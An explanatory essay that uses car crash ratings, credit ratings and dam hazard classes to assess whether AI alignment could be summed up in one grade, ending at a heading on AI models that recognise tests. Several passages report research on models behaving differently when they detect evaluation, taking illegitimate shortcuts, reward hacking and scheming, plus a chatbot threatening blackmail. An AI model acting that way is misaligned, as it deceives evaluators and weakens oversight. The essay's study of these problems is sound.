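# Single-number safety ratings in other fields and what they suggest for grading AI alignment

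## What is a single safety grade, and why would anyone want one for AI alignment?

A safety grade condenses what testers or analysts know about a danger into one mark that a non-specialist can understand at a glance. Public agencies and private firms have graded cars, bonds, dams, bridges and many other things this way for decades. An alignment grade would be a single letter, number or word for how far an AI system pursues what it is meant to pursue. The older grades are the obvious models for it, but they measure very different things.

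The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives a vehicle five stars overall when its injury risk is "much less than average" for the fleet. Overall ratings are comparable only between vehicles of the same class whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds, so a buyer cannot use them to choose between a large SUV and a small sedan.

An AAA bond is a tradable loan with the highest rating given by S&P Global Ratings, a large credit rating agency. The rating means an "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments". The risk is default, which is when a borrower or security fails to make the promised payments. Ratings from Moody's, a competitor, reflect both the chance of default and the size of the loss if it happens.

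A "high hazard" dam is one whose failure would probably kill somebody. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998) assign this class regardless of the dam's condition, so even a new and flawless dam above a town belongs in it. Of the three marks, the bond's roughly measures how likely it is to fail, the car's does so only partly, and the dam's does not measure this at all.

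### What an alignment grade would measure

Alignment is harder to define than a crash injury or a missed payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It also notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. Its example is an early chatbot that produced unintended threats to blackmail and expose a user.

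Misalignment in this sense is different from incompetence. A model is misaligned if it can add but reports a false total because false totals earned it higher scores in training. If it reports a wrong total because it cannot add, it is just weak at arithmetic.

A further difficulty is deciding whose intentions count, since the safety report lists developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole. If a model helps an employee get around the company's spending controls, it is aligned with the employee and misaligned with the employer. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree even about what they are trying to align. On one view, it is simply the system's ability to carry out the tasks users give it.

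The grader must also decide whether to grade a model or a product built around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical assistants that run on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The paper writes deployed behaviour as *B = f(M, S, C)*, where *M* is the model, *S* the surrounding software and instructions, and *C* the setting, including the users and whoever oversees the system. A test of *M* alone cannot determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay constant or make no difference, and in real use neither is usually true.

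Even with all of that settled, a test shows only what a system did in the situations tested, not its dispositions, meaning what it would do in other situations. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. Two systems can give the same test answers for different reasons and behave differently later.

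Every kind of testing runs into this to some degree. AI testing has the added complication of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

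The error can also make the model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt opened with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Since test scores can err in either direction, a grader could not correct them by lowering every model's score by a fixed amount.

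### Kinds of scale and kinds of risk

An ordinal scale only ranks things, and the distance between two grades has no stated size. On a calibrated scale, each grade stands for a stated frequency of failure that people can check against outcomes. Historically, 0.91 percent of companies that S&P rated BBB defaulted within three years, against 4.17 percent of BB companies, 12.41 percent of B companies and 45.67 percent of those in the CCC/CC group. Moving from BBB to BB adds about 3 percentage points of risk, and moving from B to CCC/CC adds about 33, but the letters alone don't show this difference. If a recession doubled all four rates, the ranking would stay the same, so the grades would still be valid as an ordinal scale. They would no longer be accurate as a calibrated scale if BB had been defined as a 4 percent default rate.

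A safety grade can also be either relative, comparing a thing with its peers, or absolute, comparing it with a fixed standard. Suppose a car's occupants face a 10 percent chance of serious injury in a certain crash, when the average car's figure is 15 percent. The car is better than average. If the average later falls to 9 percent and the grader updates the comparison, the same car becomes slightly worse than average, though its occupants are as safe as before. It would pass a fixed limit of 12 percent both times. The reverse case is more worrying for an alignment grade. If every AI system on the market became less trustworthy, the best of them would still keep its top relative grade.

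Risk has two parts, the likelihood of a bad event and its consequence. Multiplying them gives the expected loss. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that a credit rating may reflect either the likelihood of default alone or the expected loss, depending on the agency and on what it is rating. The choice can change how bonds rank. Suppose one $100 bond has a 1 percent chance of defaulting and losing $90, and another has a 3 percent chance of defaulting and losing $30. Both have an expected loss of 90 cents, so they tie on that measure, but the first ranks as safer on likelihood of default alone because it is a third as likely to default.

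Unlike the dam's hazard class, which leaves out likelihood altogether, an alignment grade would mostly leave out consequences. It would measure how prone a system is to depart from what people intend, but the damage from such departures depends heavily on where the system is used. The same small tendency to ignore instructions matters far more in software that moves a bank's money than in software that suggests recipes.

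### How a grader builds a grade

Most grades come out of four steps, and each of them calls for judgement.

1. **Choose the tests.** NHTSA runs frontal, side and rollover tests because those types make up the majority of crashes on American roads. How a car fares when another vehicle hits it from behind does not enter the overall score.
2. **Convert the measurements into risk.** Instruments in a crash dummy record what happens to the head or chest, and the agency turns those readings into a probability of injury.
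3. **Combine the results.** NHTSA weights each type of crash by its share of real-world injuries.
4. **Cut the combined result into bands.** The bands become the stars, letters or words that the public sees.

The third step varies more than a reader of the final grade would suspect. Euro NCAP (2008), the European car-testing programme, set out a scheme that averages four areas of protection, weighted by their relative importance, which is more a matter of opinion than injury counts are. FEMA classifies a dam by the worst of its probable failure scenarios. At S&P, a committee of analysts decides, and S&P Global Ratings (2009) acknowledges that it has no formula for combining the different aspects of creditworthiness. These choices matter a great deal when results are uneven. A product that scores 95, 95, 95 and 15 on four tests has an average of 75 and a worst result of 15, and a grader could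 defend either figure as the summary.

Grouping scores into bands deliberately discards information. With a cut-off at 80, products scoring 81 and 99 get the same grade, while products scoring 79 and 81 get different ones.

For AI systems, the weak point is the second step, turning a test score into a probability of misbehaviour in use. There are plenty of tests, and anyone can average their scores and set grade boundaries, but there is no dependable way to do this conversion. Without it, an alignment grade only restates test results. The *Singapore Consensus* reports persistent difficulty in evaluating models in ways that carry over to real-world settings and predict their worst-case risks.

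### The case for a grade, and the case against

People who want a single grade for AI alignment can point to car safety ratings. Few buyers can interpret a crash-test dummy's chest readings, and fewer still could audit an AI model. A summary rating lets them compare products, which gives manufacturers a reason to compete. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) reports that carmakers respond to the ratings by improving their vehicles beyond the legal minimum. Fewer than 30 percent of the vehicles NHTSA tested for model year 1979 would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash, compared with 98 percent for model year 2007. The trend is encouraging, although regulation and technology also changed over those decades, so the ratings can't explain all of it. Rules also need thresholds. Dam regulators use hazard classes to decide how conservative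 a design must be, and some investors are allowed to buy only bonds above a certain rating. AI developers and regulators already use risk assessments to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold that requires action, and a threshold is much easier to write into a law or contract when there is a single figure to compare with it.

Critics object that a single grade hides what a careful user most needs to know. A car can earn a high star rating even though fuel leaked or a door opened during the test, because NHTSA flags such safety concerns with a separate symbol and leaves them out of the overall score. A single grade can also hide gaps in the testing. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven benchmarks and found none that scored whether a model's output helps the user to check it, so a grade averaged from those benchmarks would leave out that quality without showing that it was missing.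 They propose reporting a profile of several results instead of one score. Fine gradations can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Coval and colleagues point out that the ten credit grades from AAA to BBB- cover annual default rates of only 0.02 to 0.75 percent. On average, neighbouring grades differ by less than one default a year per thousand borrowers, which is a very small difference to estimate in advance.

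Some of this disagreement can be tested, because a single number makes most sense if scores on different alignment tests rise and fall together. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large collection of tests for traits such as factual accuracy, scheming and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). The average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The best single summary of the results captured 28.2 percent of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21 percent expected by chance, which suggests that the tests have something in common but that most of the variation lies outside it.

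Their training experiment gives more support to the idea of a single grade. They rewarded one model for beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health, and it scored better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. The training evidently changed something that affects performance across many of these tests. Yet the improved model scored 0.983 on a set of alignment questions and 0.400 on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where higher scores are better on both. The average of the two is 0.69, but a company planning to use the model for programming would find the 0.400 more useful.

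## How is a crash-test star rating computed, and does it predict deaths?

Car ratings convert a test measurement into a probability of harm, a step that alignment grades lack. NHTSA's conversion formulas are based largely on laboratory crashes with human cadavers, in which researchers recorded which loads caused which injuries.

According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the agency set up the programme in 1978 and began frontal tests in 1979. It added a side test in 1996 and rollover ratings in 2000. It began giving stars with the 1994 model year. In the frontal test, five stars then meant a 10 percent or lower chance of serious injury, four stars meant 11 to 20 percent, three stars 21 to 35 percent, two stars 36 to 45 percent, and one star anything higher. In 2008, NHTSA decided to add an overall score, new dummies and new star bands, starting with 2011 models.

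### From a dummy's readings to a risk of injury

The 2008 system has three crash tests. In the frontal test, the car hits a rigid barrier at 35 mph with a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman in the front passenger seat. In the main side test, a moving barrier hits the car at 38.5 mph, with one dummy in the driver's seat and another in the rear seat. In the pole test, the car goes sideways into a narrow pole at 20 mph with the small female dummy in the driver's seat.

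NHTSA puts each reading into an injury risk curve, a formula for the chance that a real person would be injured at that reading. The table applies the curves to the driver of a hypothetical car in the frontal test, where *x* is the reading.

| Body region | Reading | Risk curve | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Head Injury Criterion of 250 | Φ((ln x − 7.45231) / 0.73998) | 0.45% |
| Neck | Nij of 0.30 | 1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969x)) | 6.68% |
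| Chest | 25 mm of compression | 1 / (1 + e^(12.597 − 0.05861 × 35 − 1.568x^0.4612)) | 2.59% |
| Thigh and knee | 2.0 kilonewtons of force | 1 / (1 + e^(5.7949 − 0.5196x)) | 0.85% |

The Head Injury Criterion is a score for the cumulative force on the head, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Nij combines the force along the neck with the force bending it. NHTSA also calculates neck risk from tension and compression separately and uses the highest of the three results, usually the one from Nij. The 35 in the chest formula is the average driver's age.

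The next step combines the four risks into the chance of at least one injury:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

For this driver, that is 1 − (0.9955 × 0.9332 × 0.9741 × 0.9915), or 10.3 percent.

Multiplying in this way assumes that injuries to different parts of the body are independent, so a broken rib would make a neck injury neither more nor less likely. Real injuries may well cluster, because a frail person is more likely to suffer several at once. The driver's combined risk would be 6.7 percent if everyone with a head, chest or leg injury also had a neck injury, and 10.6 percent if no one had more than one of these injuries. The formula's result is close to the upper limit, so it is cautious. But the cut-off for five stars is 10 percent, and in this case assuming independence lowers the driver's seat rating by one star.

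The neck curve gives a 3.8 percent risk of injury even with no load on the neck, which is more than a third of the combined risk allowed for a five-star car. NHTSA reworked a chest curve for side crashes because it had the same kind of flaw. The head, neck and chest curves count serious injuries, but the thigh and knee curve also includes moderate ones, so the combined figure is only loosely a "probability of serious injury".

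### From the risks to the stars

For the small woman in the front passenger seat, NHTSA keeps the head and neck curves but adjusts the chest and leg curves, because a smaller body tolerates less. It divides chest compression by 0.817 and replaces 0.5196 in the leg formula with 0.7619. If her readings are 300 for the head, 0.40 for the neck, 18 mm for the chest and 1.5 kilonewtons for the leg, her combined risk is 11.3 percent.

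The side tests use the same head curve, with the head score calculated over a longer period. The other curves are as follows.

| Occupant and test | Reading | Risk curve | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, moving barrier | Ribs, 20 mm | 1 / (1 + e^(5.3895 − 0.0919x)) | 2.8% |
| Driver, moving barrier | Abdomen, 700 newtons | 1 / (1 + e^(6.04044 − 0.002133x)) | 1.0% |
| Driver, moving barrier | Pelvis, 2,000 newtons | 1 / (1 + e^(7.5969 − 0.0011x)) | 0.5% |
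| Rear passenger, moving barrier | Pelvis, 2,800 newtons | 1 / (1 + e^(6.3055 − 0.00094x)) | 2.5% |
| Driver, pole | Pelvis, 4,000 newtons | 1 / (1 + e^(6.3055 − 0.00094x)) | 7.3% |

With head scores of 150, 200 and 350, the combined risks are 4.3 percent for the driver hit by the barrier, 2.7 percent for the rear passenger and 8.7 percent for the driver hitting the pole. The remaining calculation only requires averaging and dividing these risks.

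1. **Frontal risk** is the average of the two front seats: (10.3 + 11.3) / 2 = 10.8 percent.
2. **Side risk** starts with the driver, whose barrier result counts for 80 percent and pole result for 20 percent. That gives 5.2 percent. Averaging it with the rear passenger's 2.7 percent gives 3.9 percent.
3. **Rollover risk** depends mainly on the static stability factor, which is half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. The invented car has a factor of 1.40 and keeps its wheels down in a sharp steering test, so its risk of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash is 1 / (1 + e^(2.8891 + 1.1686 × ln(1.40 − 0.9))), or 11.1 percent. If it had tipped up, 2.6968 would replace 2.8891 and the risk would be 13.2 percent.
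4. **Relative risk** is each of these divided by a baseline of 15 percent: 0.72 for frontal, 0.26 for side and 0.74 for rollover.
5. **The overall score** is a weighted average: (5/12 × 0.72) + (4/12 × 0.26) + (3/12 × 0.74) = 0.57.

| Stars | Relative risk: frontal, side and overall | Relative risk: rollover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.67 | below 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 to 0.99 | 0.67 to 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 to 1.32 | 1.33 to 1.99 |
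| 2 | 1.33 to 2.66 | 2.00 to 2.66 |
| 1 | 2.67 or more | 2.67 or more |

The invented car gets four stars for frontal crashes, five for side crashes and four for rollover. Overall it gets five.

### What the formula takes for granted

The weights of 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12 are based on injuries to people wearing seat belts in 1999 and later models. Other weights are policy choices. General Motors wanted the driver's seat to count for more because most cars carry only a driver. NHTSA weighted the seats equally because manufacturers would otherwise have less reason to protect people in the less-used seats.

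The pole test contributes only a thirtieth of the overall score. If the invented car's driver had a 50 percent chance of injury against the pole, instead of 8.7 percent, the car would still earn five stars for side crashes and five overall. A real car, the 2007 Nissan Quest minivan, had a head score of 5,694 in NHTSA's pole test, against a limit of 1,000, which is a 95 percent risk of serious injury on the head curve. The same model had the top overall rating in the side test run by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. NHTSA publishes the result for each seat in each test, so a careful buyer could find a one-star pole result for a five-star car.

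NHTSA set the baseline for frontal crashes at 15 percent, the average driver's risk in the frontal test for model year 2008 and half the figure for 1995 models. It put the line between three and four stars at that average and aimed to give five stars to roughly the best 15 percent of cars. It had much less data for side crashes. Only six vehicles had been through both kinds of side test, and the barrier had hit them more slowly than it does in the rating test. Their average side risk was 16 percent, and the agency again chose a baseline of 15 percent.

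NHTSA fixed the baseline so that people could compare cars from different years. "Average" in the star ratings means the average for cars from around 2008, so more new cars can earn five stars if cars improve. The legal minimum is far below that average. A car that met the frontal crash law with 20 percent to spare would have an injury risk of 52.1 percent and get one star.

Rollover risk differs slightly from the other two because it is the risk of the car rolling over, not of an occupant being injured. NHTSA treats a car's relative risk of rolling over as its occupants' relative risk of injury. It says this is "not strictly true" but that data on belted drivers show it is approximately true.

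The frontal and side scores measure how well a car protects people in a crash, so they don't reflect its ability to avoid one. NHTSA estimated in 2008 that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, prevents about 59 percent of crashes in which a vehicle runs off the road. A car with excellent crash protection could still have more deaths per mile than one that crashes less often.

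### Why weight limits the comparison

Hitting a rigid barrier at 35 mph is like hitting a car of the same weight head-on when both are travelling at 35 mph. If a 4,000-pound SUV and a 3,000-pound car instead collide head-on at 35 mph each and lock together, the wreck continues at 5 mph in the SUV's direction. The SUV's speed has changed by 30 mph and the car's by 40, so the crash is harsher than the test for the people in the car and milder for those in the SUV.

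This is why there is a 250-pound limit on comparing overall ratings. The limit applies to the frontal rating, and therefore to the overall rating, which includes the frontal result. Buyers can compare side and rollover ratings across vehicles of any weight.

### Do cars with better scores have fewer deaths?

Congress told NHTSA, in the appropriations act for fiscal year 1992, to find out whether its tests predicted deaths and injuries on the road. Simple death rates were not enough to settle this. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, noted that the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths per million registered vehicles a year and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. Most of that gap comes from who drives the two cars and how. Adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's size does not remove the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and the Toyota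 Corolla were essentially the same car, but on an adjusted index of fatality risk the Nova scored 95 and the Corolla 70.

Kahane studied head-on collisions because both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which one was reckless. In federal records, Kahane found 396 such collisions between cars from model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one of them died, and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents. For each group of cars, Kahane used the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to calculate the expected number of deaths, then compared it with the actual number.

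In 125 of the collisions, for example, one model's dummy recorded more than 56 g of chest acceleration in the NCAP test and the other's recorded 56 g or less. Eighty drivers died in the cars with the higher readings, compared with an expected 68.2. In the cars with the lower readings, 74 died, compared with an expected 77.6. After the adjustments, the risk of death was therefore 19 percent lower in the cars with the lower readings. The difference was 14 percent when dividing the cars by head score, 20 percent by force on the thighs, and 26 percent by a composite of all the readings. Kahane concluded that the driver of a car with acceptable scores had a 15 to 25 percent lower risk of death than the driver of an equally heavy car with poor scores.

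Some of these figures probably overstate how well the tests predict deaths. Kahane chose the 56 g boundary because it produced the largest difference for a sample of about that size, and fitted the composite's weights to the same collisions that the composite was then used to divide. The basic result looks more reliable, though. The legal limit for chest acceleration, 60 g, was not chosen to suit this data, and using it as the boundary still gave a 24 percent difference across 92 collisions.

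The effect is modest compared with the effects of weight and age. Kahane's formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars as among 20-year-old men in the 3,000-pound cars that hit them.

Thigh readings predicted deaths, which is also odd, since leg injuries alone rarely kill. Kahane suggests that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement, which would make a good thigh reading a sign of good overall design. If so, a test can help predict deaths without measuring what causes them. But the test could stop being useful if manufacturers improved only that reading.

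Kahane's study found no significant difference in drivers' risk of death between cars with exceptional scores and cars with average ones, so the tests were more useful for identifying cars to avoid than for picking out the best. The share of cars with poor composite scores fell from 49 percent of 1979–82 models to 9 percent of 1987–91 models, and drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 24 percent over the same period. Kahane does not attribute all of this improvement to the ratings, because new legal requirements were also pushing manufacturers to protect occupants better.

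The study supports ranking cars by frontal test results, at least at the poor end. It does not show that the stars are a calibrated scale, which would require checking whether fewer than 10 percent of people in five-star cars are seriously injured in crashes like the tests. The study also predates the present formula, and data from head-on collisions cannot show whether the side and rollover ratings predict anything.

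Other tests have done worse when compared with real injuries. In 2008 NHTSA declined to rate child seats, partly because limited tests with a dummy representing a six-year-old had not correlated with real-world data. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), an automated summary of a government proposal, reports that NHTSA wants to drop tests of whether an inflating side airbag could hurt somebody sitting too close to it, because they have shown no correlation with real-world injuries and are hard to reproduce. TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Removal of Dynamic Rollover Resistance Test* summarises the agency's more favourable general reason for the same proposal, which is that the tests on the list have achieved their original safety goals.

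### The programme in 2026

The 2011 change was the last major upgrade to the programme, and the stars still cover only frontal, side and rollover crashes. NHTSA reports on driver-assistance technology separately, with a checkmark for each system that passes. In 2008 the agency refused to let manufacturers certify their own star ratings, because a manufacturer might run several tests and report the best result. But for the checkmarks, it accepts a manufacturer's statement that the system passes.

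In late 2024, NHTSA decided to add a test of how badly a car's front end would injure a pedestrian, starting with model year 2026. It also decided to add four more driver-assistance technologies, which the Department of Transportation's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* lists as blind spot warning, blind spot intervention, lane keeping assist and automatic braking for pedestrians. In September 2025, NHTSA postponed both additions to model year 2027, agreeing with carmakers that they could not design for a pedestrian test whose procedures the agency had not yet published. It still gave checkmarks to 2026 models whose makers reported that the cars passed the new driver-assistance tests.

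The first pedestrian test results came out on September 18, 2026, nearly eleven years after the Federal Register (2015) published a plan for such tests. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers that passed. The result appears in its own box on a vehicle's page, so a car can fail the pedestrian test and still have five stars overall.

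The crash ratings will take longer to change. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* included new dummies and an angled frontal crash by 2028. In August 2026 the agency proposed delaying its updated crash and overall ratings by two years, according to PRIA. It also proposed dropping the steering test from the rollover rating, starting with 2027 models, and relying instead on a manoeuvre from the stability control regulations. The rollover stars would then depend only on the static stability factor. The public had until October 16 to comment.

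## What happens when makers, or the product itself, aim at the test?

Once buyers rely on a test, manufacturers design for it. The product may become safer in general, which is the purpose of publishing a grade, or safer only in the conditions tested. It may also detect the test and behave differently while the test lasts. A product can earn the same top grade in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the test.

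### The untested side of the car

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of a car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. It imitates clipping a tree, a pole or the corner of another car. The test is hard because the impact bypasses most of the car's front structure. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, about 10 percent of vehicles earned a Good rating when the programme began and 40 percent were rated Poor. Today virtually every vehicle earns a Good.

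Until 2016, the institute rated only driver-side crashes, because every car on the road has a driver but many carry no passenger. That year its researchers ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had Good ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | How the passenger's side held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Much like the driver's side |
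| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
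| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. The ratings also depend on the dummy's injury readings and on how well the belts and airbags controlled its movement, as Mueller and Nolan (2016) explain in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*.

The RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers had probably strengthened only the driver's side, with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal. Some of the differences between sides have causes unrelated to the test. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car, and the small differences for the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests.

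A spot check gives the best evidence that the test shaped the designs. The researchers also ran an older "moderate overlap" test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a Good. Countries that drive on the left already ran that test on that side, but no other organisation ran the small overlap test. Of the two crashes, the RAV4 protected its front passenger badly only in the small overlap one, which nobody had been testing on that side.

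The manufacturers had not deceived anyone. The institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that would get improvements into more vehicles quickly, and drivers were better protected as a result. But a family choosing a car could easily have assumed that a Good rating covered both front seats. The institute fixed this by rating the passenger side too. In 2017, none of the midsize cars in the new test had a Marginal or Poor structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Virtually all vehicles now earn a Good rating on both sides.

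### Do carmakers tune cars for the stars?

David Viano, a former General Motors research scientist, argues that NHTSA's frontal test has had a similar effect on a larger scale. In a 2024 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Viano compared 31 crash tests of small and midsize cars built between about 1980 and 2020 with national data on real crashes. The test changes a car's speed by about 39 mph, slightly more than its 35 mph approach speed because the car rebounds. Frontal crashes with a speed change of 35 to 40 mph involved only 0.33 percent of belted occupants and accounted for 8.6 percent of severe or fatal injuries. About half of all severe or fatal injuries happened in crashes with a speed change below 26 mph.

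Viano accepts that the early gains were real. In tests of cars from around 1980, the firewall between the engine and the cabin moved inward an average of 235 mm, compared with 17 mm for cars from around 2020. The driver's average head score fell by 40 percent between the 1980 and 1990 groups and kept falling after that. The later drop was not statistically significant, but with five or six cars per decade, only a large one would have been. Viano concludes that for two decades manufacturers have merely tuned belts and airbags to earn stars.

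The proposed harm comes from stiffer cars, which keep the engine out of the cabin in a violent crash but stop more abruptly in a mild one. Viano compared crash data from 1988–91 and 1994–2015. The risk of severe injury fell from 14.1 to 7.3 percent at speed changes of 35 to 40 mph, but at 20 to 30 mph it was about two and a half times higher in the later period. When applied to the same mix of crashes, the two periods' risks gave almost the same overall rate, 0.281 percent for the earlier period and 0.279 percent for the later one.

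This calculation is weaker than it looks because more than half of the extra low-speed injuries come from Viano's assumption that risk in crashes below 20 mph had risen by the same factor. If that risk had stayed the same, the study's figures would imply a fall of about 15 percent in severe injuries overall. In a separate comparison, 1.66 percent of belted drivers in frontal crashes were seriously injured in pre-1990 models and 1.39 percent in models from 2010 onwards, but the margins of error are so wide that the true risk could have stayed the same or halved.

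The study declares no conflict of interest. However, Viano is a consultant who testifies for manufacturers in lawsuits and is the journal's chief editor, according to *Why NHTSA Matters*, an article by safety advocates in The Safety Record. The article adds that Chantal Parenteau, who extracted the study's injury data, once testified that "most" of the research the two had published in the journal was related to litigation. These interests are a reason to check the analysis carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Viano also originally supported the frontal test.

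The Safety Record was responding to a later editorial, in which Viano proposed cutting NHTSA's budget by 60 percent, but parts of its reply also apply to the study. It cites IIHS research on rear impacts, where the industry had also argued that protecting people better in severe crashes meant protecting them less in mild ones. Seats that held people better in severe impacts did not have worse low-speed results or more injury claims. This doesn't prove that the same is true of frontal crashes, but it shows that such a trade-off isn't inevitable.

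Defenders also point to benefits outside the crash tests. NHTSA says about 65 percent of new vehicles meet its braking test because it added forward collision warning and automatic braking to its ratings programme and carmakers made a voluntary pledge. A study covering 98 million vehicles found 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes among vehicles with automatic braking.

Kahane found that drivers were less likely to die in cars with better scores, but this doesn't rebut Viano, because the cars were from 1979 to 1991, when Viano also sees progress. It is plausible but unproven that makers later tuned their cars to the test. The small overlap comparison is much stronger evidence of the same kind of problem, because it tested the same models in a crash that counted toward their ratings and in one that didn't.

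### When nearly everything gets the top grade

By model year 2007, almost every vehicle earned four or five stars in the frontal test. That was good for drivers, but it gave buyers little basis for choosing between cars. Chance also matters more when cars' scores are close. NHTSA once crashed 14 nearly identical 1982 Chevrolet Citations, and the driver's head score averaged 445 with a standard deviation of 117. On the agency's current curve for head injury risk, a car one standard deviation below that average has a 1.2 percent risk of serious head injury, and a car one standard deviation above it has a 6.5 percent risk. Modern cars have lower head scores, so the same proportional variation makes less difference to their risk.

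NHTSA responded by making five stars harder to earn from model year 2011. The Transportation Department's announcement, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Rolls Out Upgraded 5-Star Vehicle Safety Ratings*, said that some five-star vehicles would lose stars, partly because so many had received the top rating. Of the first 33 models rated, only the BMW 5-series and the Hyundai Sonata got five stars overall, according to CBS News' *Car Safety*. The Toyota Camry was among the models that lost stars.

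Much of the extra difficulty came from counting more measurements. The old programme recorded head readings in its side test but left them out of the stars, according to *NHTSA Revamps Five-Star Safety Ratings*. The new one counted them and added the pole test. In the frontal test, the cut-off for five stars stayed at about a 10 percent risk of serious injury, but the choice of readings can determine whether a car meets it. The invented driver in the earlier calculation narrowly missed five stars, but the head and chest readings alone would have given a risk of 3.0 percent.

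After the change, star ratings no longer gave a consistent record of progress. NHTSA told the public that a vehicle could lose stars "even if no changes have been made to the model" and that it would not revise older ratings. A used-car buyer could therefore find a 2010 car with five stars next to an identical 2011 car with four. The average rating fell in 2011 even though the new models as a group had a lower injury risk than the baseline, so a chart of average stars would have shown safety getting worse. Researchers could still compare the driver's frontal crash-test readings from before and after the change, because those measured force and movement and did not depend on the agency's star cutoffs.

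If a grader leaves its scale alone once many products reach the top, grades stay comparable over time but become less useful for choosing between products. Tightening the scale separates the products again and gives manufacturers a new target, but old and new grades then mean different things. Publishing the underlying measurements reduces this problem, provided the grader keeps some of the tests the same.

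### Volkswagen's emissions software

A car strengthened on one side keeps that strength on the road, but Volkswagen's diesel cars were clean only during tests.

In the official US emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory at scheduled speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of the test, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car that speeds up and slows down on schedule while nobody turns the wheel is probably in a laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

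The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every vehicle sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, and that the manufacturer has to certify that its products will meet the standards. The Volkswagens met the standard each time they were tested in the laboratory, so repeating the test more often or with better instruments would not have exposed them.

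Emissions measurements on the road exposed the software. Researchers working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, drove the cars with portable emissions equipment on board. The council first noticed the gap between laboratory and road results, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. Regulators investigated, and on September 18, 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act, which bans such "defeat devices". The accusation covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, so the software had worked for years.

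According to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), the EPA told all manufacturers later that month that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices and stop relying only on laboratory testing. Software that recognises one fixed routine is much less useful to a manufacturer that can't predict the next test.

### AI models that recognise a test

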